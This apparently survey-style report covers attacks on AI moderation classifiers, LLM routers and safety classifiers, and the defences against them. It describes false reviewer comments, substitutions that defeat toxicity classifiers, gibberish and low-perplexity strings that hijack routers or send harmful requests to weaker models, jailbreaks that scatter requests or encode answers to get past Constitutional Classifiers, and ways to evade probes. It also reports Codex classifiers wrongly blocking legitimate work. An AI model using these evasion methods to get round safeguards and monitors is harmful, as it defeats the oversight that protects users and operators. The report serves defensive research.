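| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 1% | 71% → 8% |

Most of the models were easier to manipulate into labeling harmless posts hateful than into clearing hateful ones. Gemma4-E4B, for instance, barely changed its labels on hateful posts but got most harmless ones wrong. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern and cleared nearly all the hateful posts. A test that counts only the hateful posts that models miss would therefore overlook many of the errors these attacks cause.

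As with the spam filters, accuracy before the attack was a poor guide to resistance. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5 were within a point of each other in overall accuracy before the attack, but about 20 points apart after it. Larger models weren't more resistant either. Among three Qwen3.5 models, the largest was the most accurate before the attack and the least accurate after it. The smallest was the most accurate after the attack, but mainly because it labeled almost everything hateful.

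A platform that tells its model to ignore reviewers loses the benefit of honest feedback. Correct comments raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same collection from 76% to 97%, while false ones cut it to 22%. When Lu and colleagues added a truthful comment before the false one, accuracy recovered to 54%, but only because the model labelled nearly everything hateful, getting 99.8% of hateful posts right and 7.6% of harmless ones. Instructing the model to set the reviewer's opinion aside brought accuracy back up to 44%.

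Ordinary users can't write in the reviewer's channel, so anyone attempting this attack would have to be a dishonest reviewer, take over a reviewer's account, or find a fault that lets user text appear there. The experiment also gives the model the final decision. On a platform where the reviewer decides, a dishonest reviewer wouldn't need to persuade the model.

### Differences between the groups that posts target

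*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) studied whether attacks affect some groups more than others. The researchers trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxic text, then attacked them with small word substitutions. The attack was white-box, meaning it could use the classifiers' internal calculations to choose the words.

Reported accuracy fell from 78–86% to almost zero, but the near-zero figures cover only texts on which the attack had already succeeded, so they were almost guaranteed. The attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of the 7,400 texts in each test, which is a more informative measure. Many of these successes did not involve toxic text escaping detection. One test set of human-written comments contained only 583 toxic ones, yet the attack succeeded on 5,026 comments against BERT. At least 4,443 of those must have been harmless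 comments that the classifier labelled toxic.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga then tried to repair the classifiers by switching off two of each one's 144 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Accuracy on the attacked texts recovered much more for some groups than for others. For BERT and the human-written comments, it rose by 50 percentage points for texts about Black people and 58 for texts about white people. It rose by 80 points or more for some religious and disability groups, but each of these had fewer than 30 examples. On a separate set of machine-written statements, the gain was as low as 10 points for texts about Chinese people, and 41 to 43 points for texts about Native Americans.

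These figures measure how well one repair works for each group. Every group started near zero, so the figures don't show whose posts an attacker can manipulate most easily. The machine-written set had only about 50 attacked texts per group on average, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

A test on a live platform gives more direct evidence of unequal protection. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming platform Twitch, by sending messages in private channels where no one else would see them. At its strictest setting, the filter caught 22% of hateful messages overall but only 12.3% of those about race, ethnicity or religion. In some collections of test messages, 98% of hateful messages about people with mental disabilities got through.

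When slurs were added to hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, it blocked all of them. Someone can therefore avoid the filter while abusing a group by leaving out slurs, which takes no technical skill or repeated testing. Relying on particular words also harms the people the filter should protect. AutoMod blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach about a group or support it.

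### Whether more training helped

More training made a large difference in some experiments and almost none in others. The results depended heavily on whether the training examples included the attack used in the test.

| Training | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform posts (Jian and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Attack success | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Platform posts | Qwen3-8B | Attack success | 91.2% | 91.4% |
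| Platform posts | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Attack success | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| False reviewer comments (Lu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy under attack | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| False reviewer comments | Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy under attack | 4.2% | 86.2% |
| Adversarial training (Furniturewala and Zubiaga) | RoBERTa, human-written comments | Accuracy on attacked texts | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Attacked texts added to training data | RoBERTa, human-written comments | Accuracy on attacked texts | 0.0% | 59.1% |
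| Attacked texts added to training data | RoBERTa, machine-written statements | Accuracy on attacked texts | 0.0% | 58.9% |

Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, training them further on 5,000 posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. Only Qwen3-4B clearly improved, mostly on pornography, where attack success fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. The attacker could still adapt to each fine-tuned model during the test, so training on earlier disguises gave little protection against new ones.

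Lu and colleagues trained their models on false reviewer comments paired with the right answers. This almost removed the effect of similar comments, which is a strong result against a known attack. But a model that had learned to ignore all reviewer comments would also do well on this test, and the platform would then lose the benefit of honest corrections.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried adversarial training, which trains a model to label inputs correctly even when they have been altered to make it err. It was unstable on the human-written comments, where RoBERTa reached 69.0% after one pass through the training data but fell to 12.4% after the second. Adding attacked texts to the training data also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary human-written comments, from 94.5% to 83.6%. About 92% of those comments were harmless, so labelling every comment harmless would have been more accurate.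 The same method caused no such drop on the machine-written statements.

The researchers measured these recoveries on texts they had built to fool the original classifiers. An attacker who wrote new texts to fool a retrained classifier would probably succeed more often, as spammers did when they found new words after each update.

### From the laboratory to a platform

The experiments test a model on its own, whereas an attacker on a platform also has to get past posting limits, account checks, user reports and human reviewers. Hosseini and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a platform could temporarily block users whose posts repeatedly fail moderation. Such blocks would hamper the *EvoHarmBench* attack if someone ran it directly on a platform, because it would need 300 posts for one cluster (12 rounds of 25). The attacker in *EvoHarmBench* also received a short explanation of every verdict,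 which is often more than a platform gives its users.

Account penalties would be less effective against an attacker who practises on another model. If about half of the prepared posts get through at the first attempt, as in the tests that moved rewrites from one model to another, the attacker has about one post blocked for each that succeeds. The success rate might be lower on a real platform, whose model may differ more from the one used for practice. Penalties would have even less effect on the formatting attack, because even the most resistant system caught fewer than one in five posts at the first attempt. Yang and colleagues limited this attack to three attempts because platforms may restrict accounts that keep trying.

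The Twitch audit gives some idea of how much these obstacles slow a determined tester. Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' chatbots, probably because of its anti-fraud measures, and another filter seems to have stopped some messages before they reached AutoMod. The researchers still sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025, using 30 developer accounts they had created. However, they had no viewers who could report them, and they kept within Twitch's limits on how fast an account can post.

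User reports help most when readers object to what they see. A hateful message has to be readable to hurt its target, who can then report it. Readers of a gambling advert may want what it offers and have no reason to complain, so user reports help less in one of the categories where the leading models did worst.

Real attackers also have advantages that the experiments leave out. They can work for months, share successful wording, buy accounts, and combine text with pictures or links. A scammer who earns money from every post that gets through can keep trying after many failures. Laboratory success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how much harmful content gets through on a platform, and it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low.

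The 5,002 posts that Jian and colleagues started with are the best evidence in these experiments that evasion also works outside the laboratory. Real users got all of them past working moderation systems. The platforms learned of the posts from user reports, so the collection is missing any similar posts that nobody reported.

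## Tests of routers, and the safety routers now in use

Researchers have published attacks on cost routers, which save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model. Safety routers keep risky requests away from a company's most capable model. Most of the evidence on them comes from the companies' documentation and users' complaints.

### How a cost router spends money

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. A small scoring model estimates how difficult each query x is, and the router applies the rule

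strong model if S(x) ≥ τ, weak model if S(x) < τ,

where S(x) is the score and τ the threshold. To choose τ, the company scores a sample of past queries. If it can afford to send 20% of traffic to the strong model, it picks the value that 20% of the sample reaches.

A router stays within its budget for using the strong model only while new queries resemble the sample used to set its thresholds. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tuned thresholds on general chat questions so that half would go to the strong model. Without any attack, the same thresholds sent it about 98% of school maths problems and multiple-choice exam questions.

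Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give the average cost for two models as

average cost = φ × (strong price) + (1 − φ) × (weak price),

where φ is the strong model's share of queries. At $10 per thousand strong queries and $1 per thousand weak ones, a 20% share costs 0.2 × $10 + 0.8 × $1 = $2.80 per thousand. Now suppose 30% of the traffic forces its way to the strong model and the other 70% splits as before. The average becomes 0.3 × $10 + 0.7 × $2.80 = $4.96, an increase of 77%, and the strong model's share reaches 44%.

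Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because it mainly affects honest users. Even if no honest query reached the strong model, the attackers' 30% of traffic would exceed the 20% budget, and the average cost would be $3.70. If attackers sent only 10% of the traffic, the company could get back to a 20% share by cutting the strong model's share of honest queries from 20% to about 11%, but many honest users would then get worse answers.

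The formula also assumes that queries to both models are equally long. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which the strong model costs 25 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the weak one and handles 2% of queries. The router cuts costs by a factor of 16.9 if all queries use the same number of tokens, but by a factor of only 1.46 if those 2% use 100 times as many as the rest. An attacker who forces the use of the strong model and also asks for very long answers could therefore do much more damage than the $4.96 suggests.

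### What it means to subvert a router

Shafran and colleagues call the software that decides which models handle a query the control plane, a term they borrow from computer networking. A system has control-plane integrity if nobody can subvert those decisions by writing adversarial queries. To make this precise, the operator states a policy, such as

(queries sent to the strong model) ÷ (all queries) ≤ ε,

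where ε is the budgeted share. An attacker succeeds by submitting queries that break the policy. This differs from evading a moderation model, because the attacker may not care what the final answer is, or may want it to stay as good as possible.

The paper considers two motives: running up a competitor's or an enemy's bill, and arbitrage. For example, an app might charge 2 cents a query because its router sends most queries to a cheap model, while direct access to the strong model costs 5 cents. A user who can always force the app to use the strong model gains 3 cents a query at the app's expense, provided the trick doesn't make the answers worse.

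The researchers tested white-box attacks and a strict kind of black-box attack, in which the attacker knows only a different router and develops the attack there, without first testing it on the target.

The attack places a short string of nonsense in front of the query. An automated search finds a string that raises the router's score, and the same string then works on almost any query. The search took between 6 and 31 minutes on average, depending on the router. Telling the router in plain English that the query was complex, a form of prompt injection, did not work well, probably because most of these routers compute a score without following instructions.

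### Results on open and commercial routers

Shafran and colleagues first attacked four open-source routers, each tuned to send about half of its queries to the strong model. When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, adding strings to the queries moved between 73% and 100% of those bound for the weak model to the strong one, and moved none from the strong model to the weak one. Strings developed on a different router were less reliable. On multiple-choice questions, they moved between 16% and 82% of the queries bound for the weak model, depending on the pair of routers.

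The nonsense rarely made the answers worse. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because the strong model was much better at maths. That makes arbitrage practical, at least where the two models differ a lot in quality.

The researchers then tried the 40 strings, unchanged, on three commercial routers, using 72 open-ended questions.

| Router | Strong model's share before | Effect of the strings | Cost of the 72 questions |
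|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% of weak queries moved to the strong model | $0.13 → $0.21–0.23 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% of weak queries moved | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of the 40 strings moved every query | $0.03 → $0.25 with those nine |

NotDiamond initially sent only 18% of queries to the weak model, so moving 15–21% of those to the strong model raised the strong model's share by only three or four percentage points. Some queries also moved the other way, which cancelled part of the gain. When the researchers chose a different strong model, the weak one initially handled 46% of queries, and the strings still moved only 13–16% of those.

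On OpenRouter, most strings did nothing, but an attacker needs only one that works. With a string that worked, the cost rose more than eightfold, because nearly all the original queries had gone to a cheap model. These tests date from late 2024, and the companies may have changed their routers since.

### Why filtering odd-looking text failed

The strings look like gibberish, so the obvious defence is to block queries that contain them. Shafran and colleagues measured each query's perplexity, which is how hard the text is for a language model to predict. For one router, a perplexity limit on maths questions caught 97% of the manipulated queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

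They then changed the search to find strings that raised the router's score and had about the same perplexity as a normal query. The same perplexity limit caught none of the manipulated queries in that test. Across ten strings per router, a manipulated maths query had higher perplexity than a normal one only about two times in three. On the other two sets of questions, this happened barely more than half the time.

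The perplexity filter failed because strings didn't have to be odd to fool the router. They were odd only because the search that produced them didn't take oddness into account. The filter measured perplexity with GPT-2, which anyone can download, so an attacker can check a string privately before using it. Avoiding the filter made the attack less effective against one router, where the share of queries it moved from the weak model to the strong one fell from 100% to 66% on multiple-choice questions. Against other routers, the share hardly changed.

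Some other defences would use up the savings that a router is meant to provide. A large language model could judge whether each query looks natural, or paraphrase it to remove the string, but this would mean calling another model for every query. Paraphrasing could also make the answers worse. A cheaper option is to watch for accounts that reach the strong model unusually often and give each account its own threshold. That would stop one attacker from using up everyone's budget, but it would also penalise people who ask genuinely hard questions, and an attacker could get round it by opening new accounts.

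### Worse answers and weaker safeguards

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that run up costs, attacks that worsen answers by sending hard queries to the weak model, and attacks that weaken safeguards by sending harmful queries to that model, which refuses less often. For the first two, the paper assumes an attacker who intercepts other people's queries and adds text to them, which is much harder than misusing one's own account. For the third, an ordinary user only has to alter their own query.

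The table shows the share of targeted queries that changed route when the attacker could see the router's scores. One router is a small model that rates how well each language model suits a query. The other is a language model that estimates how well the weak model would answer.

| Harm | Queries tested | Small scoring model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | Maths problems | 99% | 86% |
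| Worse answers | Maths problems | 95% | 10% |
| Weaker safeguards | Harmful requests | 92% | 9% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that added text, especially rare words, tends to make a query look more complex, which makes it easier for an attacker to reach the strong model and harder to reach the weak one. Still, readable phrases written without access to the scores moved 30% of the second router's maths problems and 36% of its harmful requests to the weak model.

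On the small scoring model, the attack cut the share of correct maths answers from 38% to 15% and raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 43% to 73%. The strong model gave harmful answers to about 10% of these requests and the weak one to 76%, so splitting the requests evenly between them gives 43% without any attack. Routing to save money therefore increased harmful answers about as much as the attack did afterwards. A company could avoid most of both increases by choosing a cheap model that refuses harmful requests as reliably as the expensive one.

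Zhang and colleagues also cite a news report about the router in OpenAI's GPT-5. According to the report, adding a short phrase in ordinary English before a harmful query was enough to send the query to a cheaper, less secure model, which answered it.

### A filter trained on the attacks

RerouteGuard, the defence in the same paper, compares each new query with four normal ones. A small network trained on pairs of normal and manipulated queries predicts whether the new query is of the same kind as each normal one. If most of the comparisons suggest manipulation, the system blocks the query. The check takes about 0.009 seconds, less time than any of the routers takes to route a query.

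It detected almost all manipulated queries in every test, with an average false positive rate below 2.5%. A perplexity filter missed every readable phrase. A majority vote among four routers gave almost no protection, because the same text fooled most of them.

The test strings were new, but they came from the same three attack methods as the training strings, so Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker optimise against RerouteGuard. An attacker who saw only scores never succeeded, while one with full access succeeded 26–32% of the time, compared with 86–99% with no defence. That is a large improvement, but the filter would still have a serious weakness if its internals became public. The researchers tried only one way of balancing the goals of fooling the router and fooling the filter, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

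False positives may be the bigger practical problem. Accuracy was 96% on complex queries, the ones for which people most need the strong model. If one query in a thousand is an attack and the filter wrongly blocks 2.5% of the rest, then out of a million queries it blocks about 25,000 honest ones and catches at most 1,000 attacks. The operator could send flagged queries to the weak model instead of blocking them, but then an attacker could easily worsen a victim's answers by making the victim's queries look manipulated.

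### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex users

The weaker of Zhang and colleagues' models refused less, so someone seeking harmful help would want to reach it. A safety router, by contrast, sends suspicious requests to an older or weaker model because it can do less damage, so a would-be hacker wants to stay on the newer one. An innocent user who triggers the router loses access to the better model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, describes a coding model that was the first OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level that requires extra safeguards under its framework for dangerous capabilities. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for users of its coding tool Codex, automated classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking.

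In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer wrote that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on February 12. They turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. The customer said the rerouting later returned, even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

OpenAI described such cases as a side effect of classifiers it was still adjusting. It acknowledged that the system could flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, but expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. Some commenters attributed the wrong flags to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed. OpenAI's page doesn't mention a bug or give the number of users wrongly rerouted, so the scale is unclear.

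The page helps explain why the change seemed unannounced. At first only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised notices in its other Codex products within days. Customers using the API, the interface through which software calls the model, could see in their logs which model had responded. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted what appears to be a company statement that also described the notices as still to come.

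OpenAI also applied its checks to whole accounts, so a wrong flag could affect a user's unrelated work. Users could regain access by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

Complaints continued after the notices arrived. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post, collects reports from that spring, including from a developer tidying up a user interface and from someone working on a machine-learning competition. In November, VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) relayed reporting by 404 Media that some Codex users had lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". One had been reverse-engineering Samsung television software. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming. These reports can't show how often the classifiers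 err, but they confirm that the mistakes affected people with no harmful purpose.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI has since retired both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 from Codex subscriptions, according to a June 2026 thread on its developer forum that includes a post by KenkoGeek. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead describes running an additional check while the user waits and offering a weaker model only as an option. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the company does switch models automatically for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

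| | OpenAI, Codex in February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Anthropic, Opus 5 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system checks | Traffic, for signs of cyber misuse | The request or response, and the account's recent cyber and biology requests | Every request and everything the model reads |
| What follows a flag | GPT-5.2 answers | The answer waits for another check, which may withhold it | An older model answers, or the system blocks the request |
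| What the user sees | At first, a notice only in a test version | A message about the delay, or that the content can't be shown | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered |
| What a wrongly flagged user can do | Report it, or verify their identity | Give feedback, contact support, or apply for trusted access | Edit and retry, give feedback, or apply for verification in some fields |

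Anthropic's fallback model depends on the subject of the request. Flagged cybersecurity requests go from either model to Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests, and requests about building leading language models, go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. If someone tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks the request outright.

After a switch, the conversation stays on the older model unless the user switches back. If they do, the same text may trigger the classifier again. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use the API have to set up a fallback themselves. Without one, their software receives a stop signal instead of an answer.

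OpenAI's account-level checks can still spread a mistake to requests about unrelated subjects. If many requests from an account look risky, OpenAI may apply extra checks to every request from that account. The extra checks are temporary, but new suspicious activity extends them, and reporting a mistake doesn't end them immediately.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge applies to biology, the building of language models and the extraction of reasoning, where Anthropic's false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Honest users also pay when a classifier wrongly blocks one of these requests. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, which suggests that wrong flags are more common there. Neither company's pages give an error rate, and red-team tests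 are needed to measure how well such classifiers withstand deliberate attack.

### Flags that an outsider can cause

Anthropic's checks cover web search results, files, the model's memory and content from connected services, so text that the user didn't type can trigger a fallback. This is a sensible safeguard, because someone could otherwise put a forbidden request in a file and ask Claude to follow it. But it may also let an outsider induce a false positive without access to the victim's account.

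For example, a website owner who wants AI systems to analyse the site less thoroughly could add text that resembles a dangerous request. A researcher who asked Opus 5.5 to examine the site could then end up with an older model for the rest of the conversation. If a developer had set up no fallback, the job could stop. Security analysts are especially exposed because the files they study often contain real attack code.

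Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has done this. The effect is limited, because the older model may be good enough for the task and the notice makes the switch visible. However, the user may not know which of many documents caused the switch, and switching back won't help while the text remains in the conversation. A flag caused this way is closer to Zhang and colleagues' attack on answer quality than to a jailbreak, but the attacker doesn't have to intercept the user's query.

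An outsider could do more damage through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that a customer can temporarily lose access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models after too much suspicious activity. If the customer hasn't given each of its own users an identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. A hostile user of a security company's chatbot could therefore send suspicious requests until the service stopped for everyone else. If each user has an identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day limit ends.

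### How a router learns from its own decisions

The open-source routers that Shafran and colleagues attacked were trained on people's comparisons of different models' answers to the same queries. These comparisons show whether a query needed the strong model. A router in service usually sends each query to only one model, so its records don't include an answer from the other model to compare.

Suppose a router sends 1,000 queries to the strong model and every user is satisfied, although the weak model could have answered 600 of them. The records show 1,000 successes but not the wasted money. If the company retrains the router on these records and treats each successful route as correct, the router learns to keep sending similar queries to the strong model. Wrongly sending a query to the weak model is easier to notice because people complain about bad answers, though many don't complain and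 some can't tell that an answer is wrong.

Averages can hide the second kind of mistake. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right on 99% of queries but wrong on every question about one type of drug interaction. A router trained to maintain average quality could send those questions to the cheap model indefinitely.

An attacker can make the bias worse. Queries that force the router to choose the strong model tend to get good answers, so the records count them as successes for that model. Retraining could then teach the router to treat text resembling the attacker's string as a sign of difficulty. This would be a form of data poisoning that requires only an ordinary account. Neither Shafran and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a router that retrains on its own traffic, so the strength of the effect is unknown.

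A company can correct much of the bias by sending a small random sample of queries to both models and comparing the answers. At the prices in the earlier example, doing this for 1% of queries costs an extra 0.01 × (0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $1) = $0.082 per thousand queries, about 3% of the $2.80 average.

Safety routers have a similar gap in their records. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask users to report wrong flags and use the reports to adjust their classifiers. If a classifier wrongly flags 1,000 people and 50 report it, the other 950 cases may look like correct flags. People who were flagged correctly can also report a mistake, in the hope of making the classifier less strict. Running both models wouldn't show whether a request was dangerous. Someone would have to review a random sample of flagged and unflagged requests.

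## Red-team tests of classifiers that guard AI models

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. AI companies have focused much of their red-teaming on the classifiers that stop chatbots from helping people build weapons or break into computers, so these are probably the most heavily tested moderating models. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The biggest worry is a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every harmful question in a subject. A single answer would be of little use to an untrained person trying to make a weapon, who would need many correct answers and couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

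### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a safeguard that Anthropic developed against universal jailbreaks. It starts from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the chatbot may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers turned the list into training data in four steps:

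1. A language model without safety training writes questions on the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The researchers add a pool of harmless questions and answers, to reduce false positives.

They then trained two language models on the result. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the chatbot's answer token by token as it is written, and cuts it off if the score gets too high. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate fresh examples, which avoids much of the relabelling that an ordinary trained classifier needs.

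Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracted answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The researchers traced one apparent success to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

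The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be used in a real product. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more lenient version, which raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, the chatbot refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. Human testers spent their thousands of hours on the strict prototype, not on this more lenient version.

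### A cheap probe, then a stronger classifier

Anthropic later had people attack a system of the same design, set to refuse only about 0.1% of ordinary conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours each on average. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a long harmless text. Others got the chatbot to answer in a code that made no sense without the prompt, which defeated a classifier that checked only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues had described the coded-answer problem in theory.

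Such tricks also make the chatbot less competent. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. Running it on all traffic cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers, so the researchers built a cascade. In an intermediate version, the first stage was a small language model, and because it checked everything it still accounted for about 77% of the cost. The final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaces that model with a probe:

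1. As the chatbot processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each token.
2. The system averages the scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag.
3. If the average stays below a threshold, the conversation continues with no further check.
4. If it crosses the threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the whole exchange.
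5. The system combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The formula for the last step is

final score = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score),

where a positive score means "probably harmful" and a negative one "probably harmless". Suppose a student's question about toxins gets 1 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The final score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, so the answer would go ahead if the limit were zero.

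The probe adds very little computation because the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Training the probe was harder because the labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer that is still in progress and may be harmless so far. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so that it wasn't penalised for passing a harmless opening.

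Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system flagged about 500 for refusal. The table compares the system with its predecessors. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
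|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe system needs far less compute, but the evidence that it is also the most secure system is much weaker, because testers found very few vulnerabilities. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade before it, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. Even at the rate for the older pair of classifiers, that chance would be about 12%. Both figures treat queries as independent, which they aren't. After an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, it's reasonable to conclude that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute the safeguard needs without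 an obvious loss of security.

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack that succeeded against deployed classifiers and produced universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

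### Google's rule for uncertain cases

Google built probes to detect requests for help with hacking. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since put such probes into service. The cascade uses two thresholds, one low and one high:

- If the probe's score is at or below the low threshold, the prompt passes.
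- If the score is between the thresholds, a language model decides.
- If the score is at or above the high threshold, the system flags the prompt.

Anthropic's cascade sends every suspicious exchange to the classifier, however high the probe's score. Google's cascade sends only exchanges with uncertain probe scores, which saves money but leaves no way to correct false positives with high scores.

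Kramár and colleagues set thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on legitimate security questions. The first weight is so high because attacks are rare and nearly all users are harmless. The low weight on security questions means that more of the false positives fall on security professionals.

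When the cascade passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt. The saving is certain, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure that the cascade was more accurate.

The table gives error rates for three classifiers: a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, the probe that the researchers selected, and Flash.

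| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

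The averaging probe failed on long prompts because harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones, just as harmless words defeated spam filters. If ten consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 9,990 tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.99, which looks safe. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and takes the highest, which here is 5.

When a language model rewrote attacks as stories, 42.5% of them still got past the selected probe, even though the model had only one attempt at each and no feedback. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Harmful hacking requests are also hard to detect because they look so much like everyday security work. Google's error rates are therefore difficult to compare with Anthropic's, which come from tests on weapons questions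 and cover answers as well as prompts.

### What the first stage passes

In both cascades, the stronger model never checks what the probe has passed. The share of attacks that get through is therefore

share missed = a + (1 − a) × b,

where a is the share that the probe passes and b is the share of the remaining attacks that the classifier passes. If a is 5% and b is 2%, the cascade misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%. A perfect classifier would reduce that only to 5%. Correlated failure, which weakens two models that both check everything, hardly matters here, since one mistake by the probe is enough.

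A company can lower the first threshold so that the probe passes fewer attacks. For its earlier cascade, Anthropic chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks in its red-team records, but it already knew about those attacks. In the final system, about 94.5% of live traffic gets only the probe's check. But the probe keeps scoring while the chatbot answers, so an attacker has to keep the score low throughout the exchange. A probe that checks only prompts, like Google's, doesn't have this advantage.

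Experiments on small open models suggest that a probe can miss many more attacks when attackers optimise against it. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every attack that used a fixed method to avoid the tokens the probe checks, such as delaying the harmful part. When the researchers generated 21 variants of an attack and used the one with the lowest probe score, the probe caught only 65%. A more specialised probe on a Mistral model caught none of the attacks adapted to it. This kind of search would be slower against Anthropic's or Google's chatbots, because users don't see the probe's score and can't tell whether the probe or the classifier let a successful request through.

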